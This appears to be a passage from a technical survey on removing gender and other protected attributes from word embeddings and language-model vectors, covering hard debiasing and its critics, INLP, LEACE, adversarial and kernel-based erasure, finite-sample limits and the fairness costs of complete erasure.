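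The choice of first names also matters. Gonen and Goldberg used names because both methods already handle words such as "girl" and "brother" well. Hall Maudslay and colleagues later added 5,000 paired first names to the list of words to equalize, using a variant of hard debiasing that removes two directions. On news text, the career and family test was no longer significant, and its effect size fell from 1.74 to 0.59. But the clusters of biased words remained almost as pure as before. Treating the words in a WEAT test can therefore largely fix its score while having little effect on the rest of the vocabulary.

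The clustering result also holds for Dutch embeddings. In *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), hard debiasing lowered clustering accuracy by 0.006 in one case, 0.004 in another and not at all in a third.

Gonen and Goldberg considered the remaining bias more worrying than the bias that had been removed. Even with debiased vectors, a program that screens résumés might learn from past hiring decisions to mark down words that are common in women's résumés, and then mark down other words with similar vectors. By contrast, it is unlikely to do harm by completing analogies about "he" and "she". The paper did not test such a program, so it shows that this kind of discrimination is possible but not how often it would happen in a real system.

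### Why the clusters survive

An example with invented vectors of three numbers shows what happens. Let the first coordinate be the gender direction, with positive values for female.

| Word | Original vector | After neutralizing |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.768, 0.224) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| engineer | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

Neutralizing sets the first coordinate to zero and rescales the vector to length 1, so the direct bias of all three words falls from 0.6 to zero. But the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" barely changes, from 0.97 to 0.96, while the cosine between "receptionist" and "engineer" is now 0.28. Someone who knew only that "nurse" used to lean female and "engineer" male would correctly guess from the new vectors that "receptionist" used to lean female. The classifier does essentially the same thing with 300 coordinates.

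This works because the second coordinate correlates with gender in these words, although it is at right angles to the gender direction. It might represent working with patients and visitors, for example. Deleting the gender coordinate leaves the second one unchanged.

In real embeddings the effect of neutralizing is usually smaller still. If two words of length 1 have a cosine of $c$ and gender components $a$ and $b$, their cosine after neutralizing is

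$$\frac{c-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

If two words have gender components of 0.08, the average size for occupations in the Google News vectors, removing those components lowers a cosine of 0.5 between the words to 0.497. With components of 0.3, it falls only to 0.45. Most words therefore keep nearly all their neighbours, which keeps the embedding useful but also preserves the old groups.

The natural response is to remove more directions. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, studied this in three word embeddings, GloVe, word2vec and FastText. Such embeddings are old, but Kocadag, Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, point out that they take little computation to run and that many language-processing tasks still use them. Kresin and colleagues computed the principal components of the differences between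 gendered words and removed them one after another. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%.

Removing the first component cut direct bias to near zero in all three embeddings, and it stayed there as more components were removed. The WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again. When components were removed one at a time, only the first had much effect on direct bias, and none had a strong effect on the WEAT score. Each additional removal also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words tended to lose more of their original neighbours.

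Some of these results follow from the method itself. Direct bias is the projection on the gender direction, which is usually estimated by the first component, so removing that component must bring direct bias close to zero. Removing another component at right angles to the earlier ones also cannot reduce the distance between the old and new vectors. The behaviour of WEAT and the loss of neighbours are empirical findings, and they suggest that the associations WEAT measures lie partly outside the directions in which pairs such as "he" and "she" differ. If so, removing more of those directions is an inefficient way to reduce these associations, because it also loses neighbours.

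### Was the bias hidden or removed?

Gonen and Goldberg were right that the old gender labels remain easy to recover. They also acknowledged that Bolukbasi and colleagues had described indirect bias in the longer version of their paper. But they objected that the paper treated it as a nuance, did not measure its extent before and after debiasing, and offered no method for dealing with it. This criticism seems mostly fair. Reducing associations between neutral words was one of the paper's stated goals, and the softball example is its main evidence of progress.

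It is more doubtful that what remains should be called bias. The tests show that words that leaned toward the same gender before debiasing still cluster together afterward, possibly because of their meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already warned that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender.

Gonen and Goldberg's most female words in the Google News vectors included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which the list of gendered words had evidently missed. Their 500 most male words included "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery", all common in sports reporting. A good embedding should place these sports words near each other. Some of the 92.5% surely comes from shared topics, but a few examples can't show how much.

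Gonen and Goldberg accepted part of this in later papers with other researchers. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues wrote that "engineer" and "car" may each have a stereotyped link with men, but that the link between the two words might have little to do with gender and should then stay. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, including both Gonen and Goldberg, noted that "chemist" could count as male in the neighbour test simply because it lies near other scientific words that used to lean male.

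George, Chew and Needell (2023) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that it is unclear how dispersed stereotyped words should be. Without a target, an accuracy of 50% is not obviously better than one of 70%.

### Separating gender from shared meaning

George and colleagues also proposed a way to separate the two. Their idea is to look at how often two words occur together in text about men and in text about women, and then to ask what the overall frequency would be if neither word leaned towards a gender. Suppose people describe engineers as handsome three times as often when the engineer is a man, and "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman. If it referred to each equally often, the frequency of "handsome" near "engineer" would change by a factor of

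$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac23\cdot 3+\tfrac13\cdot 1}=\frac67$$

So one seventh of the association arises because most of the engineers are men. If "car" is equally common near male and female engineers, the same calculation gives a factor of 1, and that association doesn't change. George and colleagues correct the word counts this way before training the vectors. They report lower bias on common tests with a small loss of quality, but the method reduced only some of the indirect stereotypes they looked for.

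The method has two weaknesses. First, most words in a text have no "he" or "she" nearby, so the program must estimate a passage's gender from its other words, and those estimates rely on the associations under study. Second, separating the influence of gender from everything else does not fully separate stereotypes from meaning, because an association can be objectionable even when it is equally strong in text about men and text about women.

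A useful placebo test would be to delete a harmless direction, such as the one from "winter" to "summer", and check whether the words that used to lie at its two ends still cluster. They probably would, because deleting one direction barely changes most cosines. If the clustering were as accurate as it was for gender, the 92.5% would mainly reflect how little deleting any single direction changes the embedding, but the remaining gender clusters could still be harmful.

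Changing the training text gives more direct evidence about causes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she" in a random half of the documents and trained new vectors on the result. They also swapped first names, pairing each of the 2,500 most common male names with a female name of similar frequency. Swapping names matters because an earlier version of the method did not swap pronouns that referred to a named person, so a sentence about Tom, "a successful and powerful executive", still linked executives with men.

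They scored the clusters with the V-measure, which is 1 when clusters match the old gender labels exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. Swapping names as well as gendered words reduced the score by 58% on news text, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. Names and gendered words therefore seem to cause a large part of the clustering. The rest may come from shared meaning or from stereotypes that the swap leaves in the text. For example, "he is a handsome engineer" becomes "she is a handsome engineer", which still puts "handsome" next to "engineer". On Wikipedia, a classifier still predicted 88.9% of the old labels after the swap.

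### Later methods on the same tests

Several groups then designed methods with Gonen and Goldberg's tests in mind. Kumar and colleagues found each neutral word's 100 nearest neighbours and pushed the word away from those with which it had a $\beta$ above 5%, while keeping it close to its original position. They then calculated $\beta$ from the original vectors but took each word's neighbours from the debiased ones, because $\beta$ is always zero when calculated from neutralized vectors. The weighted average share of neighbours with a $\beta$ above 5% was 0.038 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe, 0.015 for hard-debiased GloVe and 0.006 for their own method.

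By this measure, hard debiasing more than halved the indirect bias, which counts against the claim that it only hides bias. GN-GloVe scored worse than ordinary GloVe. But $\beta$ measures only the part of two words' similarity that comes from the gender direction. In the invented example above, the $\beta$ of "nurse" and "receptionist" is 1.5%, so Kumar and colleagues' method would not adjust that pair.

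Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. They retrained GloVe on a text in which every sentence containing "boy" appeared twice. The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Their method therefore removes one direction that seems to reflect frequency before applying hard debiasing. On 500 male and 500 female words, clustering accuracy in GloVe fell from 100% to 62.1% with hard debiasing alone and to 55.5% with the extra step. In word2vec, it fell from 99.3% to 74.3% and 52.3% respectively.

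Wang and colleagues chose which direction to remove by trying each candidate and keeping the one that gave the lowest clustering accuracy on the most biased words, so it is no surprise that the last figures, which come from the same test, look close to success. The WEAT effect for career and family words, which they did not use to choose the direction, stayed large and significant, at 1.53 with the extra step and 1.55 without it.

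Their figures for the older methods also differ from those of Gonen and Goldberg. Hard-debiased word2vec scored 74.3%, compared with 92.5% in Gonen and Goldberg's tests, and GN-GloVe scored 100%, compared with 85.6%. The two groups filtered the vocabulary differently, which may explain part of the gap. The exact percentages in this literature depend heavily on the set-up, but every version of the test finds more clustering than chance after hard debiasing.

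Other methods did well on some tests and badly on others. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) used a nonlinear method and improved on earlier scores. One of its variants showed no significant bias on two of three WEAT tests, but a classifier could still easily separate male from female words. Ravfogel and colleagues removed 35 directions, finding each by training a new linear classifier to predict the old gender labels. The V-measure of the clusters fell from 100% to 0.31%, and bias was no longer significant on any of the three WEAT tests. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later protected about as well against linear classifiers by removing a single well-chosen direction. It changed the words' neighbours less, but its WEAT results were worse.

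The 35 projections did not remove all the bias either. The correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's old label dropped from 100% to 49.3%, and the kind of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used also did no better than chance. A small neural network still predicted the label correctly for 85.0% of the words.

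## Can information about a protected attribute be removed completely?

Whether a protected attribute can be removed completely while keeping most of the other information depends on which predictors must be unable to recover it. For linear predictors, an exact solution that needs little computation has existed since 2023. For predictors of every kind, complete removal requires the altered vectors $Z$ to have the same distribution in every group, but no method is guaranteed to achieve this from a finite set of examples.

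### Deleting one direction at a time

*Null It Out* used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to delete 35 directions from word embeddings. INLP first trains a linear classifier to predict $A$ from the vectors. The classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+b$, so only the part of $x$ that lies along $w$ affects its prediction. INLP subtracts that part, as neutralizing does with a word's gender component, and the classifier then makes the same prediction for every vector. A new classifier may still predict $A$ from another direction, so INLP repeats the procedure until new classifiers do no better than a constant guess.

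INLP can take many rounds to remove information. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used it to try to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

An invented example shows how INLP can delete too much. The gender code is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the experience code is 1 for long experience and −1 for short experience. Each person's vector has two entries, the sum of the two codes and the experience code alone.

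| Person | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Mean difference deleted | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, long experience | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, short experience | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, long experience | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Man, short experience | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
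| Mean squared change | | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first classifier subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives the sex code exactly. After INLP deletes that direction, women still have higher entries than men on average, so INLP must run a second round. Only one direction is left, and deleting it erases experience too.

### Equal means and the smallest edit

Belrose and colleagues proved exactly what it takes to defeat linear predictors. Linear guardedness, the state in which no linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess, holds if and only if every group has the same mean vector:

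$$E[X\mid A=a]=E[X]\quad\text{for every group } a$$

"Better" here means a lower average loss, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as the cross-entropy loss that logistic regression minimises. Convexity means that the loss at an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.

If the mean vectors for women and men are equal, no linear predictor of gender can beat a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss on the women is at least the loss of its average prediction for them. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its prediction for the women's mean vector. The same holds for the men, and equal means give equal predictions, so the predictor's overall loss is at least that of a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to the best constant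 guess lowers the cross-entropy loss, so some linear predictor beats every constant.

The theorem explains why *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* needed only one projection to match INLP's performance against linear classifiers. That projection removed the direction of the difference between the group means. INLP's classifiers usually give a different direction, because a good classifier also accounts for correlations between the representation's entries.

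In the example, the difference between the means is (2, 0), so setting the first entry to zero achieves linear guardedness. But it also loses the information about experience in that entry. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids this with the formula

$$Z=X-W^{+}P\,W\,(X-E[X])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Between these steps, $P$ picks out the directions in which the rescaled vectors covary with $A$. With two groups, a mean difference of $\delta$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

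$$Z=X-\delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(X-E[X])}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Up to scale, the fraction is the least-squares linear prediction of $A$ from $X$. LEACE therefore estimates how strongly a vector resembles one group and moves it a corresponding distance along the line between the group means. In the example, the fraction is half the difference between the two entries, so LEACE changes the first entry by −1 for every woman and by 1 for every man. Both entries then record experience but not sex. Because the fraction depends only on $X$, one can apply a fitted edit to people whose sex is unrecorded.

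No other edit of the form $Z=MX+b$ achieves linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change. To see why, consider the change $D_i$ that an edit makes to entry $i$. It has to cancel that entry's covariance with $A$, which is $c_i$. Let $\hat A$ be the best linear prediction of $A$ from $X$. The prediction error $A-\hat A$ is uncorrelated with every linear function of $X$, so $D_i$ has the same covariance with $\hat A$ as with $A$. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and therefore

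$$E[D_i^2]\ \ge\ \frac{c_i^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat A)}$$

The two sides are equal when $D_i$ is a multiple of $\hat A$ (measured from its mean), and LEACE changes each entry by such a multiple. The argument also works for any weighted sum of entries, so LEACE makes the smallest edit no matter which directions of the space one considers most important.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Of the three methods they compared, only LEACE reduced a linear classifier's gender accuracy to chance with a small edit. RLACE, which searches for a projection that defeats a linear adversary, came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster. After LEACE was applied, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

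### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Suppose that after erasure, one group has the values −1 and 1 equally often, while the other always has 0. Both means are zero, so logistic regression makes the same guess for everyone. But the squared value is 1 for everyone in the first group and 0 for everyone in the second. Neural networks can approximate squares, which helps explain how He and colleagues' small network could still detect the hidden attribute after LEACE.

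If the groups are equally large, a simple cut-off can still predict group membership with 75% accuracy, by guessing that everyone with a value above 0.5 belongs to the varied group and everyone else to the other. This rule applies a threshold to a linear score, but the theorem does not exclude it because accuracy is not a convex loss. An employer who invited everyone above 0.5 would invite half of one group and nobody from the other. *LEACE* lists parity for all linear classifiers as equivalent to equal means, but the example shows that this can only refer to their average scores, not to demographic parity in decisions that apply a threshold to the score.

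Equalising the variances as well would make squaring useless. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) lists a method called QLEACE that defends against all quadratic predictors. But suppose the second group has the value 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2 equally often. Both groups now have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but anyone can still tell them apart, because only the first group has values of 1 and −1. Matching more averages of this kind rules out more predictors, but others may still succeed.

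### Leaks through a later classifier

People usually erase an attribute $A$ from vectors so that they can train another classifier on them, for example one that predicts professions. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether this classifier's predictions $\hat Y$ can reveal $A$. It calls vectors log-linearly guarded if binary or multiclass logistic regression can extract almost no information about $A$ from them.

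If the second classifier has only two possible outputs, its predictions cannot leak more than the vectors do, provided the vectors are guarded against classifiers that apply a threshold and then output one of two fixed probabilities. Someone who sees only a yes or a no can guess one group for "yes" and the other for "no", guess the reverse, or ignore the answer. Each strategy amounts to a threshold on a linear score of $Z$, so if no such threshold predicts $A$, the yes or no cannot predict it either.

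The vectors with values of −1, 1 and 0 do not satisfy this assumption, since a threshold on them predicts the group correctly 75% of the time. For such cases, Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that if the groups are equally large and no linear threshold beats guessing by more than $\epsilon$ in accuracy, the groups' rates of "yes" and "no" differ by at most $4\epsilon$ in total. In the example, $\epsilon$ is 0.25, so the bound is 1. The groups' invitation rates differ by 0.5 and so do their rejection rates, so the total difference equals the bound.

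Reducing $\epsilon$ to zero would require the two groups to have identical distributions, because Cramér and Wold proved in 1936 that groups have identical distributions if every linear threshold splits them in the same proportions. No predictor of any kind could then recover $A$, so the bound is mainly useful when $\epsilon$ is small but not zero.

A classifier with more than two labels can reveal the attribute even from log-linearly guarded vectors. For example, one group might occupy the top-right and bottom-left quarters of a plane and the other group the remaining quarters, with both means at the centre. Logistic regression again cannot predict the group. But a classifier with four labels can compute a linear score for each quarter and choose the label with the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. The chosen label reveals the quarter and therefore the group.

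Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors with RLACE, then tested on Bias in Bios whether classifiers using those vectors still leaked it. Ordinary classifiers that distinguished two professions leaked little about gender. Classifiers with four to eight labels, trained specifically to leak gender, revealed it almost perfectly. Those labels did not stand for professions, so the experiment shows what a hostile user of the vectors could do. An ordinary classifier of 28 professions might leak much less.

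### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to defend against nonlinear predictors by including one in the training. An encoder $f$ produces the vectors $Z=f(X)$, an adversary $g$ tries to predict $A$ from them, and a task classifier $h$ tries to predict $Y$. The three train together on

$$\min_{f,h}\ \max_g\ \ L_Y\big(h(f(X)),Y\big)-\lambda\,L_A\big(g(f(X)),A\big)$$

where $L_Y$ and $L_A$ are the losses of the task classifier and the adversary. The adversary adjusts itself to reduce $L_A$, while the encoder adjusts the vectors to increase $L_A$ and keep $L_Y$ low. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight erasure gets. Programmers often implement this with a gradient-reversal layer, which passes the adversary's training signal to the encoder with the opposite sign.

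If the adversary were the best possible predictor at every step, its failure would prove that the vectors contained no information about the protected attribute. In practice, it is a network of limited size that gets only a few updates before the vectors change again, so the encoder can make it fail by rearranging the information instead of removing it.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that a new classifier trained after the encoder was finished could still recover the attribute, according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026). Chance-level accuracy by the adversary during training is therefore weak evidence that the attribute has been erased. The minimum check is to freeze the encoder and train new classifiers, preferably of several types, on its output.

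### Measuring dependence of any form

Kernel methods use a formula instead of an adversary. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two vectors are and corresponds to an inner product in a larger space of nonlinear features. Early kernel methods applied linear erasure in that larger space. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against predictors that are linear in those particular features. Belrose and colleagues likewise report that erasure with one kernel does not carry over well to others.

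Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, instead minimises a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For $n$ people, its usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}(Z,A)=\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)$$

$K_{ij}=\exp(-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ is close to 1 if the vectors of people $i$ and $j$ are close together and close to 0 if they are far apart. $L_{ij}$ can be 1 if $i$ and $j$ belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $H=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ subtracts averages, and the trace adds up the products over all pairs. The result is large when members of the same group are closer together than members of different groups. In the whole population, HSIC with this kernel is zero only if $Z$ and $A$ are independent.

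If two people in one group have the values −1 and 1, and two people in the other both have the value 0, HSIC is 0.044 with $\sigma=1$. Replacing the kernel with the ordinary product $z_iz_j$ makes HSIC exactly zero. The original kernel therefore detects a difference that appears in the groups' squared values but not in their means.

Another problem with HSIC is that shrinking all the vectors towards one point lowers it without removing any information, because anyone can enlarge them again. Obliviator therefore rescales the vectors before measuring HSIC.

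In each round of Obliviator, a small neural network first learns to transform the vectors in a way that lowers their HSIC with $A$ but keeps it high with the original vectors, the round's input vectors and, if available, the task labels. Then Obliviator searches for functions of the transformed vectors that covary strongly with what should be kept but not at all with $A$. The values of those functions become the input for the next round.

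Akbari and colleagues also tried a single network without these rounds. When it had four hidden layers, neural-network probes could predict gender only at chance, but a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural-network probes became about as accurate as the support vector machine. The information had still been there, but the probes had trouble learning from the data in its original form.

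They therefore tried to predict gender from every method's output with ten classifiers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and reported the highest accuracy. Chance accuracy on Bias in Bios is 53.7%, the share of men in the dataset. With BERT's standard vectors and no profession labels, the best earlier method reduced accuracy to about 8 percentage points above chance. With vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, and with the labels available during erasure, it reduced accuracy to about 14 points above chance. Obliviator reduced accuracy to close to chance in both cases.

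The last few points of gender-prediction accuracy took the longest to remove. On BERT's standard vectors without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance.

Another of their results casts some doubt on whether the erasure was complete. If $Z$ were independent of gender, men and women would get each predicted profession at the same rate. The average gap between those rates was 0.0204 before erasure and 0.0147 afterwards. If that average counts all 28 professions equally, someone who saw only the predicted profession could guess a person's gender correctly about 60% of the time in a sample with equal numbers of men and women. So either this gap comes from an earlier stage of erasure or the ten classifiers missed some remaining gender information. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee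 for the best nonlinear erasure is still an open problem.

### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Simai and colleagues partly answered this question with a method they published in October 2026. They assume that a vector $X$ combines the attribute $A$ with everything else, $U$, that $U$ and $A$ are independent, and that different combinations of $A$ and $U$ always give different vectors. An encoder turns $X$ into $Z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $X$ from $Z$ and the true value of $A$. Training minimises the decoder's squared error plus a multiple of the HSIC between $Z$ and $A$.

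The decoder's purpose is to preserve information. Since it receives $A$ separately, $Z$ only needs to contain the rest. If $Z$ is a function of $X$ and independent of $A$, then

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid A)-H(X\mid Z,A)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the encoder. The second is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ and $A$ are known, and it is zero if the decoder can reconstruct $X$ perfectly. So if $Z$ is independent of $A$ and reconstruction is perfect, $Z$ keeps as much information about $X$ as any representation independent of $A$ can. Simai and colleagues call this perfect nonlinear guardedness.

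However, the theorem assumes independence, which is the property that protects the attribute. It proves that a representation with this property and a perfect decoder has lost no information unnecessarily. As Simai and colleagues state clearly, it does not prove that training will produce such a representation. They also give a bound for imperfect decoders, but it concerns only how much of $U$ survives, not how much $Z$ reveals about $A$.

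The assumption that $U$ and $A$ are independent is also unrealistic for biographies, because professions differ in their share of women. A representation that recorded everyone's profession perfectly would contain some information about gender, so removing all of that information must sacrifice some accuracy. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues made the attribute depend increasingly on one part of $U$. Their method still erased the attribute, but it lost more and more of that part while keeping the rest.

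On Bias in Bios, the method kept more useful information than Obliviator. Profession accuracy with BERT's vectors was about 80% before erasure. When erasure had lowered gender accuracy to about 56%, the method's profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for each method, so typical results may be somewhat worse, but the 13-point gap is probably too large for that to explain.

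They also tried to predict the protected attribute from their vectors with other kinds of classifiers. On Bias in Bios, the most successful one compared each biography with its nearest neighbours and reached 56.8% accuracy, about three points above chance.

KINDER, from November 2026, maps vectors to nonlinear features, computes each group's average features, and deletes the directions in which the averages differ. Mogharabin and colleagues prove that the result has no dependence on the protected attribute that the chosen features can capture. They extend this guarantee to every predictor by assuming an affine model, in which group membership can only shift the features and change them linearly. Without that assumption, matching the average features leaves the same kind of gap as matching the average vectors.

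### From the fitted data to new people

Guarantees such as LEACE's are exact only for the data used to fit the method, or for a population whose means and covariances are known exactly. In practice, practitioners estimate these from a sample. LEACE makes the groups' sample means equal, but the population means differ slightly from the sample means, so a small difference between the groups remains in the population.

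The size of this difference depends on the number of entries $d$ in each vector and the number of people $n$ in each group. If one rescales every entry to a standard deviation of 1, chance gives the estimated difference in means an error with a variance of about $2/n$ per entry. Over all entries, the remaining distance between the true means is then about

$$\sqrt{2d/n}$$

With BERT's 768 entries and 1,000 people per group, this distance is 1.24 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the best linear rule would classify about 73% of new people correctly. With 100,000 people per group, the distance is 0.12 and the accuracy about 52.5%. Finding the rule requires a lot of data on people outside the original sample, so a probe trained on the same people as LEACE would not detect the problem. This kind of error may be why the linear probes used by He and colleagues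 did slightly better than chance on photographs of new people.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same problem with RLACE. A two-label classifier trained to leak gender could still extract some information about gender from biographies that RLACE had not been fitted to. They left it to future work to derive how large such leaks can be.

Nonlinear methods also estimate dependence from a sample, and they can overfit it more easily. Akbari and colleagues note that a sample with skewed proportions gives a biased estimate of HSIC. A larger sample does not solve this if it comes from the wrong population. For example, equal means in a set of online biographies do not imply equal means among the applicants for a particular job.

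### What a finite test can establish

No test on a finite sample can confirm that $Z$ has exactly the same distribution in every group, because a difference may be too small to detect in that sample or of a kind the test misses.

An experiment by Simai and colleagues shows how much the sample size matters. They used tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, with dialect as a proxy for race, and erased the label from BERT's vectors. On tweets not used for training, they computed the HSIC between the vectors and the labels and compared it with 500 values from randomly shuffled labels. The test rejects independence if the value for the real labels is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. They repeated the test on 20 separate subsamples of each size.

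| Tweets per subsample | Rejections for original vectors | Rejections after erasure, first dataset | Rejections after erasure, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Even with complete erasure, about one test in 20 would reject independence by chance, so 13 and 10 rejections are clear evidence that some dependence remained. Someone with only 1,000 tweets would have found no evidence of it. HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 84 on the first dataset and 67 on the second. In the terms used here, this is very strong mitigation rather than elimination.

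A claim of complete removal should therefore state the size of the test sample and what the attacker knew. In another experiment, Simai and colleagues tried to edit a language model's vectors to hide whether a text was toxic. One method matched the means and covariances of the toxic and non-toxic groups. New classifiers then identified toxic texts with 71.3% accuracy, where chance is 50%. But that edit is reversible, and when the researchers undid it with the known formula, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for the original vectors. A reversible edit cannot remove any information, so the lower accuracy only meant that the classifiers had more trouble finding it.

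Belrose and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem. The original vectors could in principle contain the attribute in encrypted form, which would make extracting it computationally infeasible. They suspect erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it, and conjecture that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear predictor without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

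## What does complete removal cost, and can it create new unfairness?

If a method removed a protected attribute completely, the vectors would lose some information. Programs that use the vectors would then make more errors if the groups differed in how often the outcome occurs. These errors can fall mainly on one group, so removing the attribute can satisfy one fairness criterion while violating another.

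### The smallest loss of information

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives the most information that the altered vectors can keep. It assumes a finite set of possible vectors, more vectors than groups, no vector that occurs in two groups, and an edit that sees only $X$ and not $A$. The information that $Z$ keeps about $X$ splits up as follows:

$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;A)+I(Z;X\mid A)-I(Z;A\mid X)$$

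Perfect erasure makes $I(Z;A)$ zero. The last term is also zero, because an edit that sees only $X$ cannot put anything about $A$ into $Z$ that $X$ did not already contain. This leaves the information within each group, which cannot exceed the uncertainty within each group:

$$I(Z;X)\le H(X\mid A)$$

In a vocabulary of eight equally likely words, four female ("queen", "sister", "actress", "waitress") and four male ("king", "brother", "actor", "waiter"), identifying a word takes three bits. One of those bits is gender, so removing gender completely leaves at most two. An edit can keep both by giving "queen" and "king" the same vector, and doing the same for the other three pairs. Each merged vector then identifies the pair but not the gender.

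Merging "queen" with "waiter" and "king" with "waitress" would keep just as many bits but be much less useful. A fixed rule can reach the limit only if word frequencies match across the genders, which they don't in most vocabularies. For example, a word that makes up 40% of the female words needs a male partner that makes up 40% of the male words. Otherwise, the edit has to merge more words or assign some vectors at random.

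The smallest possible loss is $H(X)-H(X\mid A)$, which equals $I(X;A)$, the information the original vectors gave about the attribute. For two groups, this is at most one bit. Existing methods can lose far more. In the same paper's tests on artificial data, linear methods such as LEACE kept much of the information but still revealed the group, while two nonlinear methods hid the group but lost much of the other information.

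Partial erasure lets a representation keep more than $H(X\mid A)$ bits about $X$, but each extra bit reveals at least one bit about $A$. Keeping 2.5 bits about the eight words would reveal at least half a bit about gender. That may be acceptable if the aim is fairness, which does not require complete erasure.

A task may need even a single bit of information, such as a person's sex. A program that predicts breast cancer risk from vectors without any information about sex will estimate the same average risk for men and women.

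### Equal selection rates when the groups differ

After complete erasure, a program that decides from $Z$ alone satisfies demographic parity, so it selects the same share $r$ of each group. Let $\pi_a$ be the prevalence in group $a$, meaning the share of its members with $Y=1$, and let $e_a$ be the share on which the program errs. The selected people and the true cases in a group cannot differ in number by more than the number of errors, so $e_a\ge|r-\pi_a|$. Adding up the two groups gives

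$$e_0+e_1\ \ge\ |r-\pi_0|+|r-\pi_1|\ \ge\ |\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) credit this bound to earlier work. They also use a version for approximate parity, where allowing a gap of five percentage points between the selection rates lowers the minimum total error by five points.

Suppose that 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have a disease, and that a program ranks every sick patient above every healthy one. It makes no errors if it selects 30 men and 10 women. Demographic parity requires it to select as many women as men, so it makes 20 errors whether it selects 10 or 30 of each.

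| Share selected in each group | Errors among men | Errors among women | Sick men found | Sick women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 missed cases | None | 10 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| 20% | 10 missed cases | 10 false alarms | 20 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| 30% | None | 20 false alarms | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

When the program selects 20% of each group, it errs on 10% of the men and 10% of the women, so comparing only overall accuracy shows no difference. But the program finds two thirds of the sick men and all of the sick women, and half of the women it selects are healthy. If it selects 10% of each group instead, men lose diagnoses and women gain nothing. Critics call this levelling down.

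### Which fairness criteria survive

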